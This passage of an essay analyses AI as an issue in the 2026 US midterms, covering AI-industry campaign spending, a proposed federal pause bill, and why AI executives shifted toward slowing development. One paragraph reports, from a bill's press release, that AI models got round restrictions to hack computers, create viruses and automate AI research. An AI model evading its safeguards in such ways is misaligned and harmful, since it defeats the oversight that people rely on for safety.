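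The two results are compatible, because a voter can have many major factors but only two top issues. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which can raise electricity bills whether or not AI threatens anyone's life. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who used unease about data centres to defeat sitting Republicans. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, from the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), likewise attributes the backlash against data centres less to abstract fears than to electricity bills. So AI mattered in the election, but this is little evidence that voters were thinking about extinction.

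Election results for candidates backed by AI money are also hard to interpret. Leading the Future, a campaign network backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposes strict regulation. It and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points.

Public First, a campaign group backed by Anthropic (not the London polling firm), called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). But several Republicans backed by Public First also lost (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*), and a Democrat backed by Leading the Future kept his seat. Party affiliation seems to explain these results at least as well as the issue of AI does.

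Primaries are a fairer comparison because the candidates belong to the same party. In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favoured AI regulation, and he lost. By autumn, though, the industry's funds were spending more cautiously. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that the two biggest AI networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries but only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races. He thinks they retreated when they saw how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future says it considers money more effective in primaries.

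Casar called the results an "early tremor" of a bigger political earthquake over AI. He and Sanders had wanted their bill to be a priority if Democrats won Congress. They will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Trump could still veto it.

### What changed people's minds

Most Americans polled in autumn 2025 already favoured a pause, so the general public may not have needed much persuading. The heads of AI companies changed most clearly. Altman and Amodei accepted the risk in 2023 by signing the Center for AI Safety's statement, but they did not sign the pause letter. In September 2026 both wanted the industry to move more slowly.

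New evidence is the simplest explanation. According to the press release for Sanders and Casar's bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, people had learned in recent months that AI models could get round restrictions to hack computers, create new viruses and automate AI research. Anyone who learned this could reasonably raise her estimate of the risk, which would explain her later support for stronger measures without assuming a bias about distance.

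But the same events also made the danger feel more real, as they did for Altman, and observers can't easily tell a stronger feeling from a higher estimate. Amodei had put the chance of things going very badly at 25% a year before his essay. If he still thought so when he wrote it, something other than a higher estimate must have moved him, perhaps fear or a better chance that competitors would agree. The large expert surveys came before the summer, so they cannot show whether estimates rose after the attacks.

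Prominent people probably also helped by making it more acceptable to speak out. The employees' letter came out in July, Coxon resigned in September, and Amodei's essay and the bill followed within weeks. Each may have made it easier for the next person to speak, or all may have been reactions to the same attacks. The 2025 statement is a slightly better test because it came before the attacks. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban eleven months after the statement, which suggests that a public call for a ban was not enough by itself.

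People may also have been judging milder proposals. Amodei's essay and the White House accord call for less than the pause letter did, but the bill doesn't fit this explanation because it includes prison penalties and has no fixed end date. Yudkowsky's essay may have made later proposals look moderate by comparison, as one of the forum's commenters predicted in 2023.

Byrnes's prediction was half right. Congress had passed no slowdown by the election, but many AI researchers had come to support one, and few seemed to see people worried about safety as enemies.

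The attacks affected people differently. Trump had access to the same news as Sanders but became no more willing to slow AI down. He may have thought extinction unlikely, cared more about growth, or feared falling behind China. Any of these would have led him to give the same speech.

The record also can't show whether people would now accept the most extreme part of Yudkowsky's proposal, being willing to bomb a data centre. Sanders and Casar would rely on treaties and export controls to stop other countries, so members of Congress can support their bill without deciding that question.
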